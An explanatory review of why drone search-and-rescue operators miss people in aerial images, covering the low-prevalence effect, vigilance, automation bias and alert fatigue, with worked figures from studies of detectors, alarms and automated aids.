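The participants missed some people who were not well hidden. One of the hardest to find was in an open field, in a pose that the detector recognised easily, and only 12 per cent of the unaided reviewers marked that person. Gotovac and colleagues explain that people in black or white clothes looked like shadows or stones. Reviewers also tended to miss people at the very edge of a photograph, and often marked only one person when an image contained two.

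People also overlook small objects in aerial photographs more often than large ones, and they are more likely to miss an object whose colour differs from the example they have in mind. Someone searching the images for the red jacket the family described may miss the hiker if the hiker is wearing a grey fleece instead.

Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024), in *Psych-Occlusion*, studied partly hidden people more systematically. They used almost 5,000 drone photographs of 100 actors, taken from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres away and labelled with how much of the actor was visible. Paid online participants each searched 13 images with a magnifying tool. Participants found fewer people as distance grew and as more of the body was hidden.

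These participants were untrained, but they could take as long as they liked, and the researchers excluded the work of anyone who did not search properly. They also knew that each image contained a person, so they can't have missed people because they expected an empty image. Some people in the images were too small or too well covered for a careful viewer to recognise.

At 30 metres, participants in the experiment took an average of 18 seconds to find the person in an image covering 2,500 square metres. At that rate, one viewer would need two hours without a break to search a square kilometre. Real images would probably take longer, because almost none of them show a person and the viewer has to decide when to stop looking.

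The detector that Russell Bernal and colleagues tested also had trouble with heavy cover, performing poorly beyond 10 metres when less than half of the person was visible. Operators are therefore least able to make up for a detector's misses when branches or rocks hide most of the body. The person in the open field in Herzegovina is a better case for combining operators and software, because the detector easily found someone whom most reviewers missed.

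### Searching with and without a drone

The Norwegian and Herzegovinian figures describe how well people search the imagery. *Drone Efficacy Study* (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018) examined whether drones help the search as a whole, by comparing ground teams that had a drone with ground teams that did not. The drone manufacturer DJI ran the trials with the European Emergency Number Association and a research firm, Black Channel.

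The organisers randomly assigned 52 rescuers to teams of four, which searched hilly terrain in Ireland and Wales over four days. The target was an empty rescue suit, yellow above the waist and black below, lying where a hiker might have fallen. Teams had up to an hour to find it in each search. Pilots flew manually, without automated detection, and did not use thermal cameras because of the warm weather.

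Teams with a drone found the suit in 23 of 30 searches (77 per cent), and teams without one found it in 17 of 20 (85 per cent). With so few searches, this gap could easily be due to chance. In the 19 pairs of searches that the organisers could compare directly, the drone teams were faster by an average of 191 seconds (just under 20 minutes compared with just under 23). Eyerman and colleagues say the times varied too much to generalise from.

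The overall averages probably make both groups look faster than they were. The longest recorded times were 52 and 53 minutes, below the one-hour limit, so the averages seem to exclude the ten failed searches. Drone teams failed more often, so their faster times in successful searches do not mean they are faster at finding people in general.

The rescuers' comments suggest why the drones did not help more. The suit was hard to see in bright sun, drone teams reported many false positives, and some pilots did not know all of their camera's settings. No team had a documented procedure for searching with a drone. The results are eight years old and are weak evidence about current cameras or well-trained crews. But each search had a single target, a realistic feature that the Norwegian exercise lacked, and about a fifth of all the searches did not find the target.

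### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by asking observers to look for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of other objects. Observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

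Other researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage X-rays and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that training does not remove it, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when targets are present in 10 per cent or fewer of searches.

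There are two main explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They may give up on each image sooner, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that research has consistently found mainly the second, a stricter response criterion, with little loss of sensitivity.

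The effect on a search can be estimated from the formulas for d' and c. Suppose observers raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty images when targets are common. With a hit rate of 93 per cent, d' is 3.1 and c is about 0.1. If the hit rate then falls to 70 per cent and d' stays the same, c rises to about 1.0 and the false alarm rate drops to about 0.5 per cent. (Only the hit rates come from the 2005 experiment.) In 2,000 empty photographs, the reviewer would now raise about 10 false alarms instead of 100. The search manager might see this as an improvement, because fewer teams would be sent to check false alarms, but the reviewer would also miss about four times as many people.

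In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) dispute how general the effect is. They argue that observers who see mostly empty displays get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly, even when they have noticed the target. Observers who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. If that is the main cause, a squinter who can go back to the previous photograph should be fairly safe from the effect. But later attempts to reduce the effect were less successful, and the participants in Herzegovina missed a third of the people even though they could return to any image.

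Feedback also matters, because laboratory observers often learn after each image whether they were right, and so learn how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards, blood cells and unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when observers got such feedback. In other search tasks, the effect was weaker without feedback but did not disappear. Squinters rarely learn about their misses, which might protect against the effect, but they do hear when a drone has checked a mark and found a tree stump. Feedback only about false alarms could make them stricter about what they mark, although none of these experiments tested that.

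### Attention during a long watch

Rarity affects a reviewer from early on, but attention can also fade over time. Psychologists have long studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people who watch a display for occasional signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these experiments are brief, whereas a medical screening image stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

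Watching live drone video is closer to the vigilance experiments than reviewing photographs is. If the operator's mind wanders for 20 seconds, the hiker may appear and leave the screen in that time. Someone reviewing photographs can look again, but only if they notice that their mind wandered. After hundreds of empty images, they may click through several without properly searching them.

Mind wandering may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This is hard to reconcile with the view that observers mainly become stricter about what they report, because inattention should also make them worse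 at telling targets from background. The two accounts also suggest different remedies: breaks for lapses in attention, and an instruction to report doubtful shapes for observers who are too strict.

Giving up early is a less likely explanation for misses in live video, since the aircraft controls how long each spot stays in view. But observers still miss targets more often in moving displays when those targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes this to how strongly an item has to stand out before the observer responds to it.

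None of the rescue trials measured how performance changes over a long shift. Nilsen and colleagues made the forest areas smaller so that all searches would take about the same time and fatigue would not distort the comparison. Gotovac and colleagues gave participants only about 50 photographs per set and did not compare early ones with late ones. A real search in Croatia can produce more than 2,000 photographs in a day, and a reviewer needs 5 to 45 seconds for each, or 3 to 25 hours in total. The 66 per cent in the experiment by Gotovac and colleagues may therefore describe a reviewer near the start of a shift better than one near the end.

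### Knowing that one person is missing

Unlike a baggage screener, a squinter knows that there is someone to find. This could make squinters search harder and report more doubtful shapes, particularly if the person may still be alive. But few of the images will show the person, and the team usually can't be sure that any do.

Suppose a survey has 2,000 photographs, with a 50 per cent chance that exactly one shows the missing person. Each photograph then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of showing the person. If the reviewer has correctly ruled out the first 1,900, the chance that the person is in the remaining 100 is only about 5 per cent, or 1 in 2,100 for each photograph. Throughout the review, the reviewer has good reason to expect that the next photograph won't show the person.

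If the team instead knew for certain that one photograph showed the person, and the reviewer had made no mistakes so far, each of the last 100 photographs would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the one. But a reviewer who finds only 66 per cent of people may well have missed the person already, so the chance is about 1 in 750 for each of the last 100.

People may also respond differently to what they are told than to what they see for themselves. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study of explosive hazards in a simulated rescue, cites earlier evidence of this difference. A squinter is told that someone is missing, but then sees hours of photographs showing only rocks and trees. No experiment has yet measured whether the briefing or the photographs influence squinters more.

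The laboratory figures can't establish the size of the effect either. Most experiments use a prevalence of 1 per cent or more, at least 20 times that of the survey above. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied the rarest targets, using data from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. But the players had to remember 78 kinds of illegal item, while a squinter has one person's description. A miss rate of 73 per cent is therefore too high an estimate for a search, although squinters probably also miss more targets when targets are rarer.

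Someone reviewing images for exactly one person may stop at the first plausible figure, as the participants in Herzegovina often did in photographs with two people. If that figure turns out to be another walker, someone still has to examine the remaining images. A reviewer who expects to see a whole body may also overlook a rucksack, or a helmet like the one on Monviso.

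## When do operators trust the detector too much?

Operators are most likely to trust a detector too much when it has usually been right and other work competes for their attention. They can then accept a wrong alert (a commission error) or overlook a person or clue that the detector did not mark (an omission error). Both errors are common in experiments, but omission errors are more dangerous in a search because usually no one discovers them.

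### What each error costs

Suppose an operator accepts an alert on a sun-warmed rock without checking it, and the search manager sends four people on a 45-minute walk to the spot. The round trip takes six person-hours, and their own sector goes unsearched in the meantime. But they see the rock when they arrive, and the search manager can correct the mistake the same day.

An operator who wrongly judges an image to be empty gets no feedback, and the mistake also affects where other teams search. Suppose a drone survey finds nobody and planners assume its probability of detection (POD) was 85 per cent, but it was only 50 per cent because the operator looked properly only at the images the detector had marked. If the sector had a 40 per cent chance of containing the missing person before the survey, the planners lower it to 9 per cent when it should be 25 per cent. They then send the teams elsewhere,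 although the sector may be one of the best places left to search.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested the two errors separately in a simulated process-control task. An automated aid gave correct advice for several trials, then gave some participants wrong advice and others none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. This difference may not hold in a search. Participants could notice when the usual advice did not come, but a squinter expects most images to have no mark, so an unmarked image is no sign that the detector has missed someone.

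### How attention moves away from the images

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on over-trust in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained the results mainly by where people direct their attention. In a hypothetical drone flight, for example, the pilot starts with some readiness to rely on the detector, which depends on the pilot's attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the detector has been. When the battery runs low, a gust pushes the drone off course, and the search manager calls on the radio, the pilot gives these tasks the attention that would have gone to the video, since the detector is already scanning it. For the next minute, the pilot looks at the video less often, or looks without taking much in.

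Checking the detector less usually causes no harm, because the detector is right or there was nobody to find. The pilot learns that this is safe and checks even less next time. The habit causes an error only when the detector misses someone or marks a rock as a person and the pilot doesn't notice. If the pilot discovers such a failure, they trust the detector less and check more again.

In a large search, operators get this correction for only one of the two errors. In the earlier 10,000-image survey, a reviewer who skips all the unmarked images will almost never see evidence of a mistake. The same reviewer opens hundreds of false alerts and soon learns that alerts are unreliable. Experience with the detector can therefore make reviewers suspicious of its alerts while they still trust too readily that unmarked images contain no one.

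Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" for checking an automated system too little. Experiments find it when people have several tasks at once. Biased judgement affects the decision itself. When the detector marks a rock as a person, a complacent operator reports a person without zooming in. An operator with biased judgement zooms in, sees something that looks like a rock, and still reports a person because the detector gave it a high score. More time for checking would help only the complacent operator.

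In later experiments with automated aids, some people who followed wrong advice had not checked all the relevant information, while others had checked it and discounted it. Still others had looked at the contradictory information without registering it. An operator can do the same by opening the visible-light image and closing it a second later.

The complacency account applies more to a pilot who also watches the screen than to a squinter at the base, whose only task is checking images. A squinter may still check too little because there are so many images, but the experiments on complacency are weaker evidence about that case because most of them involved competing tasks.

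### Both errors in one experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a fuller account. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

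| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These are averages per student. The 6.0 is calculated by subtracting the other results from the total. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students working alone. They also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. (In one passage Skitka puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, which would mean 35 per cent missed, but only the 41 per cent figure fits the totals.)

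Overall, the students with the aid still did better, by five events in 100. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, not of the total.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who believed the aid improved their accuracy, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. So a volunteer who says the detector "misses a lot" may still be skipping the unmarked images.

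The task resembles a search in some ways. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, much as a spot on the ground soon leaves a live video, and the joystick kept the students about as busy as a pilot who also has to watch the screen. But an event came every 40 seconds on average, whereas a search may show the missing person once or never, and the students had only course credit at stake. They could also resolve any doubt by glancing at a gauge. Operators can seldom do that with a blurred thermal image, so they may have more reason to rely on the detector than the students had to rely on the aid.

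The design also makes it unclear why the students made commission errors. The aid's instructions always called for action, while the gauge readings often implied that none was needed, so the students may have preferred to act. They may also not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and discounted the readings.

Skitka examined these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 students also showed no preference on average. Because people weighed the two sources sensibly when they could see both,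 Skitka concludes that the commission errors in the flight task came from failing to check.

These null results are encouraging, but the scenarios removed most of what makes checking difficult. The students had no screen to watch, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, whereas nobody can tell an image reviewer how often a score of 0.9 is right in a particular valley.

### How a mark draws the eyes away from the rest of the image

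A mark also affects how people search the rest of the image. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Yeh and Wickens (2001) in which soldiers searched a scene using a cue that pointed to possible enemy targets and was right 85 per cent of the time. When the cue appeared in a headset, the soldiers noticed fewer of the other targets, even though some of these were more important than the cued ones.

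*When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, reports two eye-tracking experiments in which 47 untrained observers looked for a target hidden in visual noise. Some saw computer marks on 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, observers were better overall at telling targets from distractors, but they missed unmarked targets more often than without marks. When the marks instead helped to identify what an object was, they did not improve performance or significantly harm it. In both experiments, observers with marks looked at a smaller share of the image.

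An operator can judge an alert correctly and still miss a clue elsewhere in the photograph. For example, a detector might draw a box around a boulder in a drone photograph while the missing man's backpack lies half under a bush forty metres away. The operator zooms in on the box, correctly decides that it contains a boulder, and opens the next photograph. Without the box, the operator might have searched the whole photograph and seen the backpack. Lowering the detection threshold wouldn't help much if the detector was trained to detect only people, because the extra boxes would mostly be on other boulders.

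Yeh and Wickens's soldiers were at least trained for this kind of task, but their targets, like those in the eye-tracking study, were far more common than a missing person is. Misses had no real consequences in either experiment. The closest evidence from rescue work is the experiment by Gotovac and colleagues in Herzegovina, in which reviewers who saw a detector's marks were less than half as likely as those who didn't to find a man the detector had missed. That result concerns one man in one photograph, but it agrees with the laboratory studies.

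### More convincing cues and worse mistakes

Warden and colleagues asked 56 students to find a target object among 48 models built from coloured blocks and placed around a room. Each student first studied a picture of the target for five seconds. A headset then showed them an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, a picture of it that stayed in view, or, on some trials, no cue. For half the students, the cues were always right. The other half knew that the cues might be wrong, and each type of cue was wrong on two of its 12 trials. On those trials the target was missing and the cue indicated a near copy, so the correct answer was "not present".

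| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

The map gave almost the same accuracy as the arrow when it was wrong. With no cue, students were right about 65 per cent of the time. The arrow also saved them about ten seconds per search, so the most useful cue when right led to the most mistakes when wrong. (The text also gives 57 per cent as the students' accuracy with a wrong picture, but that appears to be their error rate.)

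The wrong-cue results come from only 28 students, who each had two trials per type of cue, so 13 per cent is about seven correct answers out of 56. The students did much worse with a wrong arrow than with none, but they also made errors without a cue, so over-trust does not explain every mistake. They took longer to respond when a cue was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a problem and accepted the object anyway.

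Warden and colleagues attribute the difference to how students checked the object. With the arrow, they had to compare the object with their memory of the target, whereas with the picture they could compare the two directly. A box on a drone image works like the arrow, because it shows the operator where to look but gives little help in deciding what is there. The near copies are comparable to the boulders and tree stumps that a detector mistakes for people.

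The students' cues were right five times out of six, so following them was usually correct, but in the 10,000-image survey only about one alert in 300 is right. An operator who has just rejected forty rocks is unlikely to accept the next alert without checking it. Commission errors are more likely when the team sees only a few high-scoring alerts, because each one looks convincing and the operator has had little practice in rejecting them. The students also had nothing at stake, whereas a rescuer who wants to find someone alive may check more carefully or may be more inclined to believe an alert.

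### Does experience protect operators?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues studied the role of experience by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

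| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82% | 46% |

With correct suggestions, all three groups did about equally well. With wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. Only five radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. All the mammograms came with a suggestion, so there is no way to tell how many mistakes the same radiologists would have made on them without one.

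The radiologists were professionals reading real medical images, which makes this study more realistic than those with students and coloured blocks. But unlike in a search, every image had a suggestion and most suggestions were right, and the radiologists had to choose a category, not find a small figure in a large scene. Their answers also didn't affect any patient's treatment. The result is more relevant to an operator judging whether a marked shape is a person than to one deciding whether to look at an unmarked image.

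Experience may not help operators with unmarked images and could even do harm. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors with automated systems than less experienced ones. This fits the attentional account, because a pilot who has flown for years with reliable equipment has had many chances to learn that checking is unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and beginners are complacent, and that simple practice does not remove the problem.

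Experience of the terrain and experience of the detector probably affect trust differently. Someone who has searched the same hills for twenty years knows what sheep, lichen and wet rock look like from above, and can therefore reject some wrong alerts. But if an operator has used a detector only in exercises, where volunteers in bright jackets stood in the open and it marked all of them, they may trust it too much in a forest. No experiment has separated these two kinds of experience in rescue teams.

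A single failure can greatly reduce an operator's trust. In later experiments with automated aids, failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct results did. However, operators can learn only from the failures they discover.

### Trust in a simulated rescue

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) measured trust, workload and performance in a simulated rescue after a tornado in Houston. The 28 participants, five of whom had experience piloting drones or operating their sensors, supervised four or eight drones at a time. In each 12-minute mission, they had to find 20 survivors and deliver supplies to them. Survivors in critical need would die if they received no supplies within two minutes.

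Software suggested routes for the drones. Some routes were good, but others led outside the search area or through smoke that could damage the drones. Participants didn't know in advance that the quality would vary. They rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 during each mission, and Hartzler and colleagues compared these ratings with the participants' actions.

Participants rarely accepted suggestions without reading them. They received 841 sets of suggestions and opened 81 per cent before deciding. They accepted only 23 sets unread, or fewer than 3 per cent of the total, and rejected 96 unread. After reading the suggestions, they accepted good ones nearly three times as often as poor ones. Higher trust ratings were correlated with more unread acceptances, but not meaningfully with how well the mission went.

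The results for workload do not support the attentional account. If extra work draws attention away from checking, participants should have checked less with eight drones than with four, but their trust ratings and responses to the suggestions hardly differed. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the workload was low enough in both conditions for people to check nearly everything. Participants rated the missions with eight drones as only slightly more demanding. They found 91 per cent of the survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight, but this drop may not come from workload at all, because the search area in the eight-drone missions was also about twice as large and had the same number of survivors.

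The experiment comes closer to the pace of a rescue than the others, but it doesn't test a person detector. The map automatically displayed every survivor who came within 100 metres of a drone, so participants didn't have to examine images or wonder whether the software had missed someone. They could also see each suggested route in full and judge it quickly. The low rate of unread acceptances is therefore encouraging only for visible advice that people can check quickly. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors because participants had no chance to make any.

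### When is it reasonable to follow the detector?

Some of what these experiments count as over-trust may be sensible. Judged by accuracy alone, the students in Warden and colleagues' experiment trusted the arrow too little. Those whose cues were sometimes wrong got about 76 per cent of their answers right with the arrow, but would have got 83 per cent right if they had always followed it. Even the students whose cues were always right reached only 92 per cent with the best cue, when always following it would have scored 100.

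An operator who misses an event isn't necessarily complacent, as Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation failed. To demonstrate complacency, an experiment has to show that people looked less often than they should have, given how reliable the automation was and how much harm a failure would do.

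The flight task comes closer to meeting this demand. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students working alone gave 11.8 correct responses on average, and those with the aid gave 5.6. The necessary information was on the screen, and students without the aid used it. If the students with the aid had kept their advantage on the other 88 events and watched the gauges as closely as the students working alone, they would have scored about 95 instead of 89. They did no better than the other group at the joystick task, which suggests they weren't saving their attention for it. This is good evidence of bias, at least for a task where one glance at the gauges gives the answer.

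Eye tracking helps to show why an operator missed an object such as a backpack. If the operator never looked at it, the detector affected the search, but if the operator looked straight at it for two seconds and moved on, the problem was recognition or judgement. To show that the operator was wrong to rely on the detector, researchers also have to know how much information the detector's mark, or its absence, gave about the object.

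A missing mark can be evidence that a shape is not a person. Suppose an operator thinks a grey shape has a 30 per cent chance of being a person. The detector marks 85 per cent of people and 5 per cent of similar shapes that aren't people, but it hasn't marked this one. The operator should then lower the chance to about 6 per cent. If a person there would be half hidden by branches, and the detector marks only 30 per cent of people in that position, the chance should fall only to about 24 per cent. An operator who drops to 6 per cent in both cases gives the missing mark too much weight in the second.

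The lack of a mark may not be evidence that an object isn't a backpack. If a detector trained on people marks 5 per cent of backpacks and 5 per cent of stones, for example, the lack of a mark gives no reason to think an object is a stone rather than a backpack. An operator who dismisses a blue patch because the detector didn't mark it has made an error, even if the detector is better than any human at finding people.

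Whether to check an alert depends on how long the check and a needless search would take, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Zooming in on a marked rock takes a few seconds, while sending the ground team in the earlier example took six hours of combined time. Accepting such an alert unchecked is hard to justify, however accurate the detector is. The exception is when checking would cause a dangerous delay, for instance if the drone's battery is nearly empty and the mark appears to show someone in a river.

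Unmarked images are a harder case because checking them all takes so long. At 20 seconds per image, the roughly 500 marked images in the 10,000-image survey take just under three hours, and the 9,500 unmarked ones take about 53. On average, the person appears 1.7 times across all the marked images and 0.3 times across all the unmarked ones, so an hour spent on marked images covers about a hundred times as many appearances. It is therefore reasonable to check the marked images first and leave the others until later, or never open them if the time would be better spent on another flight. It is an error, however, to then tell the search manager that all 10,000 have been searched.

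## When do operators stop responding to alerts?

Operators are most likely to leave alerts unanswered when they expect many to be false and have other work to do. In one simulated drone mission, pilots with an error-prone alarm noticed every equipment failure when they had time to spare, but fewer than half when they were busy. Operators more often respond later, check less carefully, or answer only some of the alerts than stop responding completely.

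### Four causes of alert fatigue

People use the term "alert fatigue" for several problems that have different remedies. Suppose a reviewer closes the 300th alert of the day without zooming in. The reviewer may have concluded that most alerts are false, which is correct in a large survey, or may not have time to check them all. After 299 similar boxes on rocks, the reviewer may no longer take in what a box contains. The reviewer may also be tired from being awake since five in the morning.

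| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Justified belief that most alerts are false | Responses rise and fall with the precision of the alerts, even when the operator is rested and has time | Fewer false alerts, or quicker ways to check them |
| Too little time | Alerts go unanswered when they come quickly or other tasks intrude, and responses recover as soon as the pace drops | More reviewers, fewer alerts, or the most promising alerts first |
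| Dulling by repetition | Responses decline as similar alerts recur, although precision and pace stay the same | Merging repeated alerts, or a change of task |
| Tiredness | Performance declines with lost sleep or hours of work, on other tasks as well as on alerts | Rest, breaks and shorter shifts |

The causes often occur together, so they can't be separated using a log of opened and unopened alerts unless it also records how fast the alerts came, how many were correct and how long the operator had been working.

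Operators who believe that most alerts are false are often right. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often produce mostly false warnings. Telling reviewers to trust such a detector more would mean asking them to believe something untrue. A search manager can instead explain that a mark is worth checking even though it is probably wrong, because a look takes a few seconds and one of the marks may be the missing person.

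Multiplying the number of alerts by the time needed to review each one can show whether operators have too little time to respond. In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, the person detector marked 1,377 images and the colour method marked 5,234. At an assumed 20 seconds per image, reviewing them would take 7.7 hours and 29 hours respectively. A single reviewer with three hours could spend 20 seconds on each of 540 of the detector's images and leave 837 without a response, or hurry through all 1,377 at about 8 seconds each. This limit applies however much the reviewer trusts the detector.

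Four reviewers could check the 1,377 images in just under two hours and the 5,234 in a little over seven. One reviewer could match that by working as fast as the analyst in the Polish search, who spent less than five seconds on each mark, but might overlook more people at that pace. During a live flight, an operator who needs 20 seconds per alert can check at most three a minute, and at that rate has no time to watch the rest of the video.

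### False alerts and misses in simulated drone missions

Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming that nothing is there when no alert appears). False alerts should reduce compliance because they make an alert weaker evidence, while misses should reduce reliance because they make the absence of an alert weaker evidence. If the two responses are independent, reviewers whose detector marks many rocks but never misses a person should become slower to act on its marks but still skip unmarked images.

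Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested the prediction in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Pilots steered a simulated drone through waypoints, looked for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for equipment failures, which an alarm helped them notice. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) summarises the results. When the alarm missed more failures, only reliance changed, as predicted, but when it gave more false alarms, both compliance and reliance seemed to change. The measurements were too coarse to establish the effect of false alarms on reliance.

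In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking. Thirty-nine student pilots flew the simulated drone, inspected buildings through its camera, looked for small camouflaged targets along the way and watched the gauges. Each pilot faced ten equipment failures. One group had no alarm, a second had a perfect alarm, a third had an alarm that missed one failure and gave three false alarms, and a fourth had an alarm that missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

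| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed when not busy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures noticed when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

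When the pilots were not busy, the groups with an alarm all responded within about three seconds on average. But when a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alarm. They also spent about seven seconds longer checking the gauges before they responded. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so these delays left little time to catch it.

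This alarm signalled nine of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, so about three in four of its alarms were true. Yet busy pilots with the alarm noticed fewer than half as many failures as busy pilots without one. Distrust alone doesn't explain this, because the same pilots noticed every failure when they had time. Distrust led them to miss failures when other work competed for their attention.

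Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges within about four seconds when it did sound, roughly as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. But they spent more of their time watching the gauges and found fewer targets on the ground, although the difference in targets could be due to chance. Each group had only about ten pilots, and their ten failures were divided between busy and quiet periods, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

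Dixon and colleagues then gave people many more errors to react to. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge, and had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether its reading was outside the safe range. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. A synthesised voice announced failures to three of the four groups.

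| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts (of 40 failures) | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' d' for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Response time after a correct alert | – | 0.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.4 s |

The aid with false alerts made students slower and worse at telling failures from normal readings than they would have been without help. The aid with misses did not clearly do either, even though it flagged only a fifth of all failures. Students who used it responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

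The students who heard many false alerts did not ignore the voice. They agreed with 93 per cent of the correct alerts but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35 per cent of the false alerts, so low trust didn't protect them, perhaps because the gauge was so hard to read.

Students whose aid gave false alerts also relied on it less, although it never missed a failure. They could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, but they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Alternatively, the extra sounds may have distracted the students, or the students may have watched the gauge to judge the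 next alert faster. In some other experiments, misses also slightly reduced compliance, so compliance and reliance probably influence each other.

In these experiments, extra checking took attention away from flying or tracking. It could be useful for a squinter with no other task, because someone who has grown suspicious of the detector might look harder at the unmarked images, where any missed person would be. But the students were often reminded that checking was worthwhile, because failures occurred in half of their trials. A squinter who finds nothing in 500 unmarked images has no such encouragement.

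The gauges also have little in common with photographs of a hillside. An experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2005) was closer to a search. According to Dixon and colleagues, the pilots in it had an unreliable aid for finding ground targets and a perfect one for the gauges. False alarms disrupted the pilots' other tasks at least as much as misses did. No rescue team took part in any of these experiments.

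### Answering only some of the alarms

People can also respond to unreliable alarms by answering some and ignoring others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90 per cent of participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10 per cent or so answered all of the alarms or none.

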